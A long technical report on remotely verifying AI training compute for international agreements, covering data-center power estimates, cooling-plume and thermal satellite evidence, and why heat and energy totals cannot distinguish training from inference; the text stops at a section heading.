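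The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ operations is a round number for what a leading data center of the recent past could do in a few months. None of the proposed treaties that set a number use it. Epoch AI estimates that the leading data centers of mid-2024 had 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would take about 145 days to perform that many operations.

The reference run would exceed two of the four numerical caps on training compute listed in *How to Catch a GPU*. One proposal would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, and another would ban runs above 10²⁵. The other two would ban runs above 10²⁷ and require licenses starting at 10²⁵, so the reference run would need a license under both.

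Its power range, 120 to 210 megawatts, comes from the pair of sites above. At Omaha's 1.19 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 100,000 of them need about 120 megawatts, and at Horinger's 2.10 kilowatts they need 210. Other estimates are near the lower end. Applying Epoch's overheads to the H100's own 700 watts gives 122 megawatts for 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart give about 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s, which scales to 120, and *How to Catch a GPU* gives about 10 megawatts for 10,000, which scales to 100.

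A run could need less power than the lower end, though. Omaha's average covers chips from several years, and a run using only the kind of chips in its third building would need about 71 megawatts. If Epoch's projection for the fifth building is right, 20 megawatts would be enough by mid-2028.

The number format used to count operations also affects the result. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, while the reference run uses 10¹⁵, roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. Chips do more operations per second at lower precision, and Epoch believes that most frontier training runs now use the 8-bit format. Counted that way, the same chips would finish 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about 73 days. A threshold would have to specify the format, or two honest analysts could disagree by a factor of two about the same building.

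Chips also do some operations more than once, because developers often save memory by having them recompute intermediate results during training rather than store them. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer reports a run of 10²⁵ operations while the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An outside estimate of total operations can therefore exceed the training compute that a rule limits, even if every step of the estimate is correct.

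### When a site could have finished the run

Suppose analysts estimate from a site's cooling equipment that it has 165 megawatts of IT power. At 1.65 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the middle of the range between Omaha and Horinger, the site would have 100,000 H100-equivalents and could complete the reference run 145 days after it starts operating. The errors turn that single figure into a range of possible completion times.

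| What the analysts know | Earliest finish | Latest finish | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip type, and power to within a factor of 1.4 | day 103 | day 203 | 99 days |
| Chip type, and power to within a factor of 2 | day 72 | day 289 | 217 days |
| Power to within a factor of 1.4, but not whether the chips resemble Omaha's or Horinger's | day 75 | day 258 | 183 days |
| Power to within a factor of 2, but not whether the chips resemble Omaha's or Horinger's | day 52 | day 368 | 316 days |

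The third row seems the fairest for a foreign site that the owner hasn't tried to disguise. Its window is six months wide, longer than the run. The two ends are unlikely, since each occurs only if the power estimate and the guess about chips are both wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and the range of chip types is an 80% interval like Epoch's factor of 1.4, they combine to a factor of about 1.55 and the window narrows to days 93 through 225. But independence is a shaky assumption in arms control, because the owner chooses the chips and may choose ones the other side doesn't expect.

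All four rows keep the reference run's other assumptions. Counting in 8-bit operations would halve every figure. If utilization could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, instead of fixed at 40%, the third row's range would widen to days 60 through 344.

The starting date is uncertain too. Epoch AI's timeline lists Omaha's second building as operating from 19 November 2024, but with confidence only from 21 April 2025, 153 days later. If our 165-megawatt site could have started at any time in a 153-day period beginning on 1 January, then on the assumptions of the third row, the earliest it could have finished the reference run is 17 March. The latest is 16 February of the following year, 336 days (about eleven months) after that.

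A government that wants timely warning has to act on the earlier date. It would have to treat a run as possibly complete in mid-March, even though the best estimate, counting from the first possible start, is late May. If it waited for the later date to be sure, the developer could have been using the finished model for most of a year.

The error in capacity hardly matters for the largest sites. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At the reference run's speed and utilization, that many chips would finish 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about ten days. Errors as large as those in the third row would put the finish between day 5 and day 18. This range is much smaller than the five-month uncertainty in the start date at Omaha.

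The estimate is most useful for ruling out small sites. A site needs about 40,000 H100-equivalents to finish the reference run within a year. If its chips are no more efficient than Omaha's average and its actual power is at most 1.4 times the estimate, a site estimated at below 34 megawatts could not have finished the run alone in that time. Chips as efficient as those in Omaha's third building would lower that cutoff to 20 megawatts, and it will keep falling as chips improve.

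## Telling whether a site is running

Cooling equipment shows a site's capacity, which is the most power it could draw. Its activity is what it draws now, which can be anything from zero up to that limit. For a site in ordinary use the two are fairly close. Epoch AI puts the average power consumption of the data centers it tracks at typically 60 to 80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who knew only that a site was in ordinary use could assume 70% and would usually be within ten percentage points. (These are shares of electrical power. The 40% utilization in the reference run is a share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, and a chip that is waiting for data still draws power.)

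Evidence of activity matters most for sites that are not in ordinary use, such as a finished building with no chips yet or a site whose owner has promised to switch it off.

### How activity shows from outside

Wet cooling towers cool water by evaporating some of it. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, explain that air leaves the wet packing at the tower's base almost saturated and cools as it rises, so by the top a little of its vapor condenses into a white plume. They found such plumes in a US spy satellite photograph of the plutonium reactors at Seversk, in the Soviet Union, from September 1971. Those towers were about 30 meters across at the top, while the fans on a data center's towers are closer to 5 meters across.

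A plume is good evidence that a cooling tower is getting rid of heat. A missing plume is much weaker evidence that it isn't, because the plume's length depends on the humidity of the surrounding air, and dry cooling units never produce one.

Turning fans can leave streaks of color in optical images because many satellites record red, green and blue a fraction of a second apart. Anything standing still lines up in all three, but a moving blade is in a slightly different place in each. The streaks show that a fan is turning but don't give a reliable speed, partly because a fan with identical blades looks the same each time it turns by one blade's spacing.

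In thermal images, the most promising surfaces are the cooling units and the transformers, which warm up as more current passes through them. Roofs are less useful at a data center than they sound. In a steady state, the heat passing up through a roof equals the heat it loses to the air:

k × (indoor temperature − roof temperature) = h × (roof temperature − air temperature)

Here k is how easily the roof conducts heat and h is how easily its surface loses it. A study of a uranium plant, discussed below, used values equivalent to k = 5 and h = 15 watts per square meter per degree. With 60 °C under the ceiling and 4 °C outside, the roof is 14 °C warmer than the air. A data hall is kept much cooler, and with 27 °C under the ceiling the same roof would be about 6 °C warmer than the air. A well-insulated roof with a tenth of the conductance would be less than 1 °C warmer. The cooling system holds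 the hall at roughly the same temperature whether or not the computers are busy, so the roof's temperature changes little with the load.

Parked cars are the weakest sign that a site is running. FAS takes them to show only that staff are probably on site, and builders and electricians park there too.

Some sites burn gas to generate their own power, and satellites can measure the exhaust. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) did this for the power plant that supplies Colossus 2. They used TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures air pollution across the contiguous United States every hour. Single readings were too noisy, so they rotated the cloud-free readings so their wind directions lined up, averaged them over two weeks, and subtracted the pollution present before the turbines arrived.

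A plume was first detected in December 2025, at 530 ± 220 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. By August 2026 it had reached about 1,250 kilograms an hour. Emissions lagged behind the number of turbines installed, which suggests that the owner was running only part of the fleet.

The method worked because most of the turbines had no catalytic pollution controls. By late July 2026, only 14 of 69 had them. Gauld and colleagues calculate that the 41 permanent turbines in the site's permit, all with controls, would emit about 47 kilograms an hour, too little for their method to detect. An owner can therefore remove this sign by following ordinary pollution rules.

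### The Horinger timeline

Epoch AI combined these signs to track construction at Huawei's Horinger campus. Land clearing began in the West, North and South zones on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony. By 24 February 2025, Building 1 in the West Zone was structurally complete, Building 4 in the South Zone lacked only several cooling towers, and the shells of Buildings 2 and 5 were going up. In early June 2025, the paving and landscaping around Building 4 were mostly finished, but Building 5 still had no cooling equipment or backup generators.

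Epoch counts Building 1 as operational from 11 June 2025, because its structure was complete and some of its cooling tower fans showed colored streaks.

The next useful image is from 5 March 2026. Some of Building 1's towers appeared to have vapor above them, so Epoch judged that they were still operating. Building 4 now had its cooling towers but no visible vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch concluded that it was not yet operating at full capacity. This is the strongest inference in the timeline because the two buildings had the same weather that day. If Building 4's towers had been working as hard as Building 1's, they would probably have produced vapor too.

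By 12 May 2026, Epoch counted Building 4 as operational, citing its completed structure, streaks on some fans, and cars parked between the main building and the generators. On 7 June, Building 2 was structurally complete but still had construction equipment around it. By 18 August, Building 5 was also operational, judging by its completed structure and streaked fans. Building 6 was under construction, and work on Building 3 had not begun.

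Epoch returned to documents to estimate when Building 2 would start running. A local government announced that the building had completed an acceptance filing around 23 September, and Epoch added three months for installing the servers, which gives an estimated start of 22 December 2026.

The images in this case can indicate whether a building is on or off, but not exactly when it started. Building 4 could have started at any time in the 68 days between the March and May images. Fans also turn while engineers test a cooling system, before any customer or developer uses the building. Once Epoch counts a building as operational, it includes the building's full estimated capacity, which is 42 megawatts for Building 1, although only some of the fans had streaks.

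Building 4 was nearly complete in February 2025, but Epoch didn't count it as operational until more than 14 months later. An analyst who assumed the building was running once it was built would have credited Huawei with over a year of computing that probably never happened.

### What thermal satellites have shown so far

SatVu (2025), the British company behind the HotSat satellites, published a thermal image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, on 16 December 2025. According to the company, the image shows distinct heat signatures from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and makes clear which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

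Some equipment in SatVu's image is hotter than the rest, and the hot equipment was probably running. SatVu also said that the heat patterns reveal how energy use shifts over time, which a single image can't show. It gave no temperatures, power figures or date. It described the activity as "near-real-time", but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that the image came from HotSat-1, before that satellite's camera failed. HotSat-1 launched in June 2023 and operated until that December, according to the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*, so the image was at least about two years old when SatVu released it.

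SatVu didn't name the mine either. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that the Riot Platforms mine, which consumes about 700 megawatts, is in Rockdale. Nobody outside the company can check the reading without knowing which site it covers, when it was taken and how much power the site was drawing on that date.

SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the first images from the HotSat-2 satellite on 7 May. One shows the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced its first products refined from domestic crude. This is a small success, because the announcement confirmed what the heat suggested. A second image shows the Gorgon gas plant in Australia at night, "running at 50% operational capacity". SatVu gives no method or margin of error for that figure. Gorgon has three production units,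 so counting the hot ones would give a third or two-thirds, not 50%.

HotSat-2 has also photographed a data center in Abilene, and UP42's *SatVu* uses the image as a sample for customers. The published material does not compare the image with the site's power draw.

The most detailed thermal pictures of a data center came from a drone flight over the first two buildings at Abilene, described in *Vulcan Weekly Research*, a report by the energy data company SynMax. Every cooling module was uniformly warm, which SynMax called "definitive evidence of live AI workloads". The images are good evidence that the buildings were getting rid of heat, but they don't show where it came from. Engineers often test new cooling systems with large electric heaters, and SynMax itself expects the first warmth at the next two buildings will probably come from testing. A foreign government would also find it hard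 to fly a drone over Horinger.

### Telling 40% from 80%

Adam Bernstein, then at Sandia, a US national laboratory, ran the closest thing to an independent test, reported in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites* (2001). He compared satellite images from February 1991 and March 1994 of a plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which uses enormous amounts of electricity. Its three main buildings each covered more than 11 hectares. Between the two dates, according to plant records, the operator had shut down 85 to 90% of the equipment in Building 326.

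| Building | Change in activity | Roof temperature above surroundings, 1991 | Roof temperature above surroundings, 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | Little | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 330 | None reported | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C |
| 326 | 85–90% shut down | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C |

All three buildings stood out from their surroundings in both years, so Bernstein concluded that analysts could very likely tell that such a plant was operating, in clear weather and for most of the year. But Building 326 was warmer relative to its surroundings when it was mostly off than when it was fully running. The 1991 image was taken on a cold, windy day, and the weather changed the roof temperature more than the shutdown did.

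Comparing neighboring buildings cancels out some of the weather's effect. The difference in roof temperature between Buildings 333 and 326 grew from under 1 °C to 4 °C, as expected. Bernstein still declined to call this conclusive, because image processing could account for up to 2 °C and the wind might not have cooled every roof equally. A 5% change in a roof's emissivity (how readily it gives off heat) could shift its reading by another 2 or 3 °C. If the difference grows in proportion to the cut in activity, a drop from 80% load to 40% would have changed it by about 1.5 °C, which is less than the error.

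Modern sensors solve part of the problem. Bernstein's satellite had pixels 120 meters wide, which blended the roofs with the ground around them, while HotSat-2's are 3.5 meters wide. But smaller pixels don't help with wind or emissivity. Sunlight also adds 10 to 15 °C to a roof, by Bernstein's estimate. It reflects off surfaces at the shorter wavelengths that HotSat-2 uses, so SatVu relies on a narrower band by day than by night. Night images should therefore be better for judging load.

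An analyst with 3.5-meter images would look at the cooling units instead of the roof. For a dry unit,

heat removed = airflow × heat capacity of air × rise in air temperature

A thermal image gives some indication of the temperature but none of the airflow. If the owner keeps the fans at a constant speed, air that warms by 5 °C at 40% load will warm by 10 °C at 80%, and the difference might be visible. If the owner doubles the airflow when the load doubles, the air still warms by 5 °C.

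Counting warm units helps estimate a site's load when the owner switches units on in groups. Suppose 60 of 100 units are warm, and each is working at between half and full capacity. The load is then 30 to 60% of the site's total capacity, which rules out 80%. But some owners will run all 100 units at partial capacity, and those sites may look much the same at 40% load as at 80%.

Two related methods show that finer readings are possible with enough calibration.

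*Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes how Climate TRACE, an emissions-monitoring project, models a power plant's output from its vapor plume. The researchers trained the models on hourly or sub-hourly output data from individual plants in the United States, Europe and Australia. The models work only for plants with certain kinds of wet cooling or exhaust treatment, and for the rest the project uses averages for the country and fuel. Analysts would struggle to train a similar model for data centers, because their owners rarely publish hourly power draw.

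The other method is to measure turbine exhaust. Gauld and colleagues' two-week readings have a random error of about 213 kilograms an hour, so the difference between two readings has an error of about 300. If the Colossus 2 plant fell from its August peak to half of that, emissions would drop by 625 kilograms an hour, about twice the error. That would probably be enough to tell full output from half at a very large plant without pollution controls.

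Three passes a week would give about 62 images over the 145 days of the reference run. Bernstein found about 200 archived images of Portsmouth and kept 50 after rejecting cloudy, corrupted and unviewable ones. The same proportion would leave 15 or 16 images, or one every nine days. This is enough to show that a site ran through the period, but it is a small sample for estimating an average load that may change from hour to hour. Many satellites also pass over a place at about the same local time, so they would keep sampling the same part of the day.

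A camera that records continuously would do much better than one that takes occasional images, because the share of time a cooling unit runs is a better guide to load than its temperature at one moment. *The Urban Observatory* (2019) reports that a ground-based infrared camera pointed at a city skyline could detect individual building vents switching on and off. But such a camera needs a line of sight from nearby, which a rival government will seldom have.

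An observer using only satellites can often tell whether a site is running, but generally can't tell a 40% load from an 80% load. For a site in ordinary use, Epoch's range of 60 to 80% is a better estimate of the load than thermal images would provide.

### Confirming that a site is idle

An idle data center should have motionless fans, no vapor, and cooling units and transformers about as warm as the air. Its roof may still look hot. Bernstein warns that sunlight would keep even a completely shut-down building much warmer than its surroundings, because a hollow building sheds heat less effectively than the ground. This effect is smaller in images taken at night or in the early morning.

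One image of turning fans can cast serious doubt on a claim that a site is off, while an image of still fans proves little. Confidence in a shutdown has to build up over many images. If a running site shows a visible sign in a fraction p of usable images, the chance that it shows none in n images is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance p of seeing vapor in any one image is 0.3, the chance of seeing none in ten images is about 3%. If the owner runs the site only one day in three, p falls to 0.1 and the chance of seeing none rises to 35%. This calculation assumes that the images are independent, but a dry month could suppress the vapor in all of them.

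Analysts use similar methods to tell whether nuclear sites are running. In July 2026, Kobayashi concluded in *Satellite Image Analysis* that a Chinese plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel had probably started up, citing periodic steam emissions beside it since January. Zhang and von Hippel found in *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants Are Not Operating* that analysts could determine from commercial images whether a large enrichment plant was running "in the absence of significant concealment efforts".

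The finding about enrichment plants applies only partly to data centers. Bernstein thought five to ten clear images a year would be enough for an enrichment plant, because restarting part of one takes at least several months. A data center whose chips are still in place could restart much faster. At that rate, several images would still be taken during the reference run, but a run on a much larger site could finish in days.

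A more serious problem is that the largest sites could complete the reference run with a small fraction of their chips. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The reference run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of that total, so the owner could switch off the other 93% and still finish in 145 days. At Portsmouth, a building with a larger share of its equipment running, 10 to 15%, was too ambiguous to classify as running or idle.

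Sharper thermal images should help, since a few warm cooling units would stand out among hundreds of cold ones. But the owner could spread the heat across all the units. If the full load warms the air by 15 °C, 7% of the load at the same airflow would warm it by about 1 °C, which wind or a little sunlight could easily hide. Every fan would have to run, though, and optical images might show streaks from the moving blades. The owner would then have to explain why a site that is supposed to be off needs so much cooling.

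Bernstein recommended thermal imagery for triggering inspections, preparing inspectors for visits and reducing the number of visits needed, but rejected it as a stand-alone tool. All three uses depend on an agreement that lets inspectors in. Without one, a state that sees warm equipment at a supposedly idle site can ask for an explanation but cannot check the answer from the same images.

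## Why heat and total energy do not reveal the kind of computation

Suppose an observer had a perfect instrument that recorded a site's power draw from orbit, exactly and without gaps. The readings would still not show whether the site was training a model or answering customers' questions. The argument has four steps:

1. Nearly all the electricity that computers use leaves them as heat.
2. A site's heat output therefore measures its power draw.
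3. The same chips draw similar power for different kinds of work.
4. So neither the heat at one moment nor the total energy over months identifies the work.

Steps 1 and 2 are physics and hold almost exactly. Step 3 is a claim about hardware, and measurements support it only roughly.

### Computers as heaters

A chip computes by switching billions of tiny circuits on and off, and every switch turns a little electrical energy into heat. The stored bits that remain at the end hold a negligible amount of energy. A data center drawing 165 megawatts therefore gives off 165 megawatts of heat, whether its chips are training a model, forecasting the weather or multiplying random numbers.

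A site's heat output can lag behind its power use, because the water in the cooling loops takes time to warm up. But if the loops hold 1,000 tonnes of water, warming it by 5 °C absorbs only about two minutes of the site's heat. The errors in reading heat from a distance are much larger, but this analysis assumes for now that the observer makes none.

### What chips draw when they train and when they serve

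An H100 draws about 70 watts when idle and more as more of its circuits work, up to a limit of about 700 watts. At the limit, it slows down instead of drawing much more. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded power ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of serving (inference for users). In both, bigger models and heavier loads raised the power only until it neared the hardware's limit. After that, extra work took more time instead.

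Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a whole server with eight H100s and found that it never drew more than about 8.4 kilowatts in training, 18% below its 10.2-kilowatt rating. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, combined those data with published benchmark runs on up to 64 servers. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, tested servers with four H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US research center. The first three rows below use Newkirk and colleagues' data, and the rest use the laboratory's.

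| Work | Power | Share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 175-billion-parameter language model on 64 eight-chip servers | 7.67 kW per server | 75% |
| Training a 13-billion-parameter language model on one eight-chip server | 7.79 kW | 76% |
| Training image classifiers on eight-chip servers | 4.6 to 6.8 kW per server | 45 to 66% |
| Serving a 70-billion-parameter language model under heavy load on one four-chip server | 2.8 to 2.9 kW | 80 to 82% |
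| Solving linear equations as a stress test | 696 W per chip | 99% |
| Idle | 72.5 W per chip | 10% |

The gap between idle and busy chips is large, but training and serving language models differ by only a few points. That difference means little because the ratings cover different parts. The rating for eight chips includes fans, memory and networking, while the rating for four includes only the processors.

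The best evidence that training and inference draw different amounts of power comes from *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), which profiled production clusters at a large cloud provider. Training clusters peaked at 97% of the power set aside for them, and inference clusters at 79%. Individual servers had similar peaks in both. Clusters differ more than servers because the chips in a training run work in step and peak together, while servers answering different users peak at different times.

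Vercellino and colleagues found the opposite order when they used their measurements to simulate a year at two data centers. The one running training and fine-tuning jobs peaked at 73% of its rated power, and the one serving a language model peaked at 80%. Their language-model job probably drew less than it could have, because each chip worked on one example at a time and kept exchanging data with the server's slower main memory. Which kind of site draws more seems to depend largely on how busy the operator keeps the chips.

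Inference has no single power level either. *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) reports that chips running language models generally draw well below their power limit, because generating text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time keeps the arithmetic circuits waiting for memory. *WattGPU* (2026) reports that during bulk inference, when no user is waiting, most chips drew close to their rated power whichever of 42 language models they ran. Using the rated power as the estimate gave a median error of 4.4%.

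The design of the model explains some of this disagreement. According to *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, draw close to the chip's power limit. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them, stay below it while generating text. Power draw also depends on how many requests a chip handles at once. *The 1/W Law* (2026) models the power of an H100 doing inference as a curve from 300 to 600 watts. An operator can therefore run an inference site at anywhere from about 40% of rated chip power to nearly all of it, and a well-run training site falls within that range.

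Patel and colleagues found that peak power, as a share of provisioned power, was 18 points higher in training clusters than in inference clusters. That gap would help only an observer who knew how much power the owner had provisioned. A peak of 160 megawatts fits both a training cluster provisioned for 165 megawatts and an inference cluster provisioned for 203.

Total energy does not reveal the kind of computation either, because different tasks need very different amounts of energy. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models and found that the chips used 184 joules on average for a conversational reply and 4,625 joules for a worked solution to a problem. At those rates, 300 gigawatt-hours of chip energy could produce nearly six trillion replies or about 230 billion solutions. The same energy could also power a large part of a training run.

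Inspectors with power meters inside the building would also have some trouble identifying the kind of computation. Scher and Thiergart think classifying a chip's activity from its power consumption is likely to be difficult when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors, though it might work if the inspectors could temporarily see the code. In the RAND scheme, power meters help check that the declared work adds up to the expected total, and rerunning part of the work shows what it was. Baker and colleagues list predicting the power signature of a given workload as an open research problem.

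### Two identical campuses

Suppose two campuses have identical buildings, and each has 100,000 H100-equivalents and 165 megawatts of IT capacity. One trains the reference run, and the other answers a chatbot's users for the same 145 days. Assume the training campus draws an average of 76% of its IT capacity, like the busiest server in Newkirk and colleagues' data. For the serving campus, simulations by Vercellino and colleagues suggest 53% if users keep 60% of the servers busy on average, and 80% if every server is always busy.

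| What an outside observer records | Training campus | Serving campus |
|---|---|---|
| Halls, substation and cooling units | Identical | Identical |
| Turning fans, and vapor above any wet towers | Yes, weather permitting | Yes, weather permitting |
| Average IT power, with a perfect instrument | 125 MW | 87 to 132 MW |
| IT energy over 145 days, with a perfect instrument | 436 GWh | 304 to 459 GWh |
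| Computation the site could have done, from its size and running time | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |

The serving campus might use 30% less energy than the training campus or 5% more. In practice, an observer's estimate of IT power can easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so even a 30% difference would not reliably distinguish the two. The owner could also fill the serving campus's quiet hours with work that no user is waiting for, such as summarizing documents in bulk.

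The training campus produces a new file of parameters, which an employee could carry out on a drive, and the serving campus sends its replies out through optical fiber. Neither output is visible from above. The two campuses' power use would also vary differently over seconds and days, but an average or a total does not show those differences.

### Harmless explanations for a hot building

A state accused of training a banned model could name several lawful uses for the same electricity.

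Scientific computing can run on the same chips as AI. The 696-watt stress test in the table above was High-Performance Linpack, the benchmark used to rank the world's supercomputers. The laboratory's machine, Kestrel, has 624 H100s, and Vercellino and colleagues trained and served AI models on it even though it was built for energy research. So even a true statement that a building houses a scientific supercomputer doesn't establish what the machine computes. The largest scientific supercomputers draw only up to about 40 megawatts, though, so scientific computing is an unlikely explanation for a 165-megawatt site.

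Cryptocurrency mining is a more plausible cover story at that scale, since the mine in Rockdale uses about 700 megawatts. Mining machines repeat one fixed calculation and cannot train a model, but they can run at nearly constant power, so a mine's energy use over several months could match that of a busy training cluster. A mine already has the grid connection and much of the electrical equipment that an AI site needs, so its owner could replace some of the machines with AI chips without changing the site's total heat.

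Ordinary cloud services, such as websites, email and databases, mostly run on general-purpose processors. The heat from these processors is spread more thinly in a conventional data center, and an observer can sometimes see the difference.

### How far cooling density helps

An AI rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, can use far more power than an ordinary one. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 72-chip rack at over 100 kilowatts, against about 10 kilowatts per rack in data centers that don't run AI. A hall with 1,000 such AI racks would need at least 100 megawatts of cooling, while the same hall with ordinary racks would need about 10. The quantity to compare is

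cooling density = cooling capacity ÷ floor area

Both terms come largely from images, so this is one of the better remote tests. A very high value is good evidence of AI chips or a modern supercomputer. For example, Epoch AI sorted the zones at Horinger this way.

A low value is much weaker evidence, because an owner can spread AI chips out. One server with eight H100s averages about 7.8 kilowatts in training, so a rack holding a single server stays within the ordinary 10 kilowatts. The reference run would then need 12,500 racks. At an assumed 2.5 square meters each, including aisles, they would cover about 31,000 square meters, less than a third of Khazna's announced footprint at Ajman. The owner would pay for longer cables and more floor space, and would have to use older chips or half-empty racks, since the newest racks are designed to concentrate heat.

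Cooling density also says nothing about training versus inference. The same dense racks do both.

### Clues in the design of a site

Commercial sites sometimes have different amounts of backup power depending on their intended use. A training run can save checkpoints of its progress and resume after a blackout, whereas a service with paying customers is supposed to stay up. A site with few backup generators is therefore somewhat more likely to be for training. But cryptocurrency mines can also tolerate interruptions, and an inference company with several sites can redirect its users when one fails. AI developers buy generators anyway. Epoch AI notes that the plans for one of the data centers in Project Rainier, which Amazon and Anthropic are building, include 238 diesel generators.

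Analysts disagree about whether a data center's location reveals its use. Vercellino and colleagues say inference facilities are commonly located in or near cities to shorten response times, which would suggest that a large remote site is used for training. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and about four times as long to reach Tokyo, while a language model needs around ten seconds to write a typical long answer. By this estimate, distance hardly matters for a chatbot, though it may for autonomous vehicles and video games. Epoch's calculation is more persuasive for sites as large as the reference run needs, because their owners build wherever they can get the power.

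Links between buildings are a more promising clue. Chips in several halls can train one model efficiently only if they exchange large amounts of data, while servers answering separate users need to exchange very little. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference for verification by limiting the data that can flow in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The limit would leave room for text replies but not for the updates that training chips share. Their method requires physical access to the chips. From above, an analyst might see open cable trenches, but not how many fibers the cables contain or how much data they carry. Ordinary cloud companies also connect their buildings, so a trench alone does not show that the buildings are used for training.

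All of these clues come from commercial owners who had no reason to hide their work. A state that expects to be watched by satellite can imitate the other kind of site, often cheaply. If generators cost $1 million per megawatt, covering the 215 megawatts of facility power for our 165-megawatt site would cost $215 million, about 3% of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates the Horinger campus has cost so far. The state could also build near a city and dig cable trenches at every data center it owns. Design clues may still help when a company isn't trying to hide, or when a government started building before it signed an agreement.

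### When training consists of inference

Training and inference overlap even in pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Each step starts with a forward pass, which makes the predictions, followed by a backward pass, which calculates how to change the parameters. For a typical layer, Wang and colleagues count one matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. About a third of the main arithmetic in pre-training is therefore the same kind that an inference server does.

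Reinforcement learning makes training much harder to distinguish from inference. The developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, the same work the chips do when they answer customers.

Post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, has grown from a minor part of training to a large part of some runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) that its post-training budget exceeded 10% of the cost of pre-training. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented reinforcement learning as having used about as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations in total, the same as the reference run.

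Suppose half of the reference run is reinforcement learning, and four-fifths of that half goes into producing attempts. The four-fifths is only an illustrative assumption. Inference would then account for 2 × 10²⁶ operations, or 40% of the run. The developer could move those operations to other sites, which would look like inference sites because they would be running inference. The site that adjusts the parameters would then need 60,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000 to finish in the same 145 days. It would have to send updated copies of the model to the other sites and get text back.

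A rule that limits training has to specify whether those operations count. If training means only adjusting parameters, the rule misses 40% of this run. If training also includes producing the data, whether an operation counts can change after the chips have finished it. A chatbot's reply to a customer in March becomes training data if the developer trains on it in June, and no measurement of the chips in March could have shown that.

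Scher and Thiergart expect that international agreements may eventually have to cover inference and post-training as well as pre-training. A limit on all large-scale AI computing would restrict many more harmless uses than a narrower limit, but it would be closer to what an outside observer can estimate from a site's size and running time.

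## What changes in power draw over time reveal

The training campus and the serving campus compared above could use the same energy over 145 days, but their power draw would rise and fall in different patterns. An analyst with a detailed enough record of each site's power could probably tell them apart, so these patterns are the most promising physical evidence about a site's workload.

A large training run proceeds in short cycles called iterations. In each one, every chip processes its share of the data, and then all the chips exchange results to update the model. No chip can start the next iteration until the exchange finishes, so tens of thousands of chips speed up and slow down at the same time.

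*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how power draw varies during training, using data from real runs. A chip draws close to its maximum power while computing and can fall close to idle power while exchanging data with other chips. Power also drops when the run saves a checkpoint. The dips come anywhere from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. In the run the paper plots, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second).

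The depth of the dips depends on the model. When Patel and colleagues trained three models on an eight-chip server, power at the end of each iteration fell to 75% of the chips' rated maximum for one model, 50% for another and 20%, the idle level, for the third. In the production training clusters they profiled, power changed by as much as 37.5% of the provisioned total within two seconds. At a site provisioned for 165 megawatts, that would be a swing of 62 megawatts. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a calculated figure of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s dropping from full power to idle together.

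Power draw also jumps during inference, but mostly on one server at a time. A chip draws a short burst of power while processing a user's prompt, then less while generating the answer. Because different users' bursts rarely coincide, power draw in the inference clusters that Patel and colleagues profiled changed by at most 9% of provisioned power in two seconds, and it followed daily demand. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), power draw may also fluctuate less during inference because fewer servers work in step.

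The difference grows with the size of the site:

swing of N servers working in step = N × swing of one server

typical fluctuation of N independent servers = √N × fluctuation of one server

If 10,000 servers change their power draw together, the total swing is 10,000 times that of one server, but if they vary independently, it is only 100 times. Demand from real users isn't fully independent, since many of them wake up and go to lunch at similar times, but those changes take hours.

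### Classifying workloads from their traces

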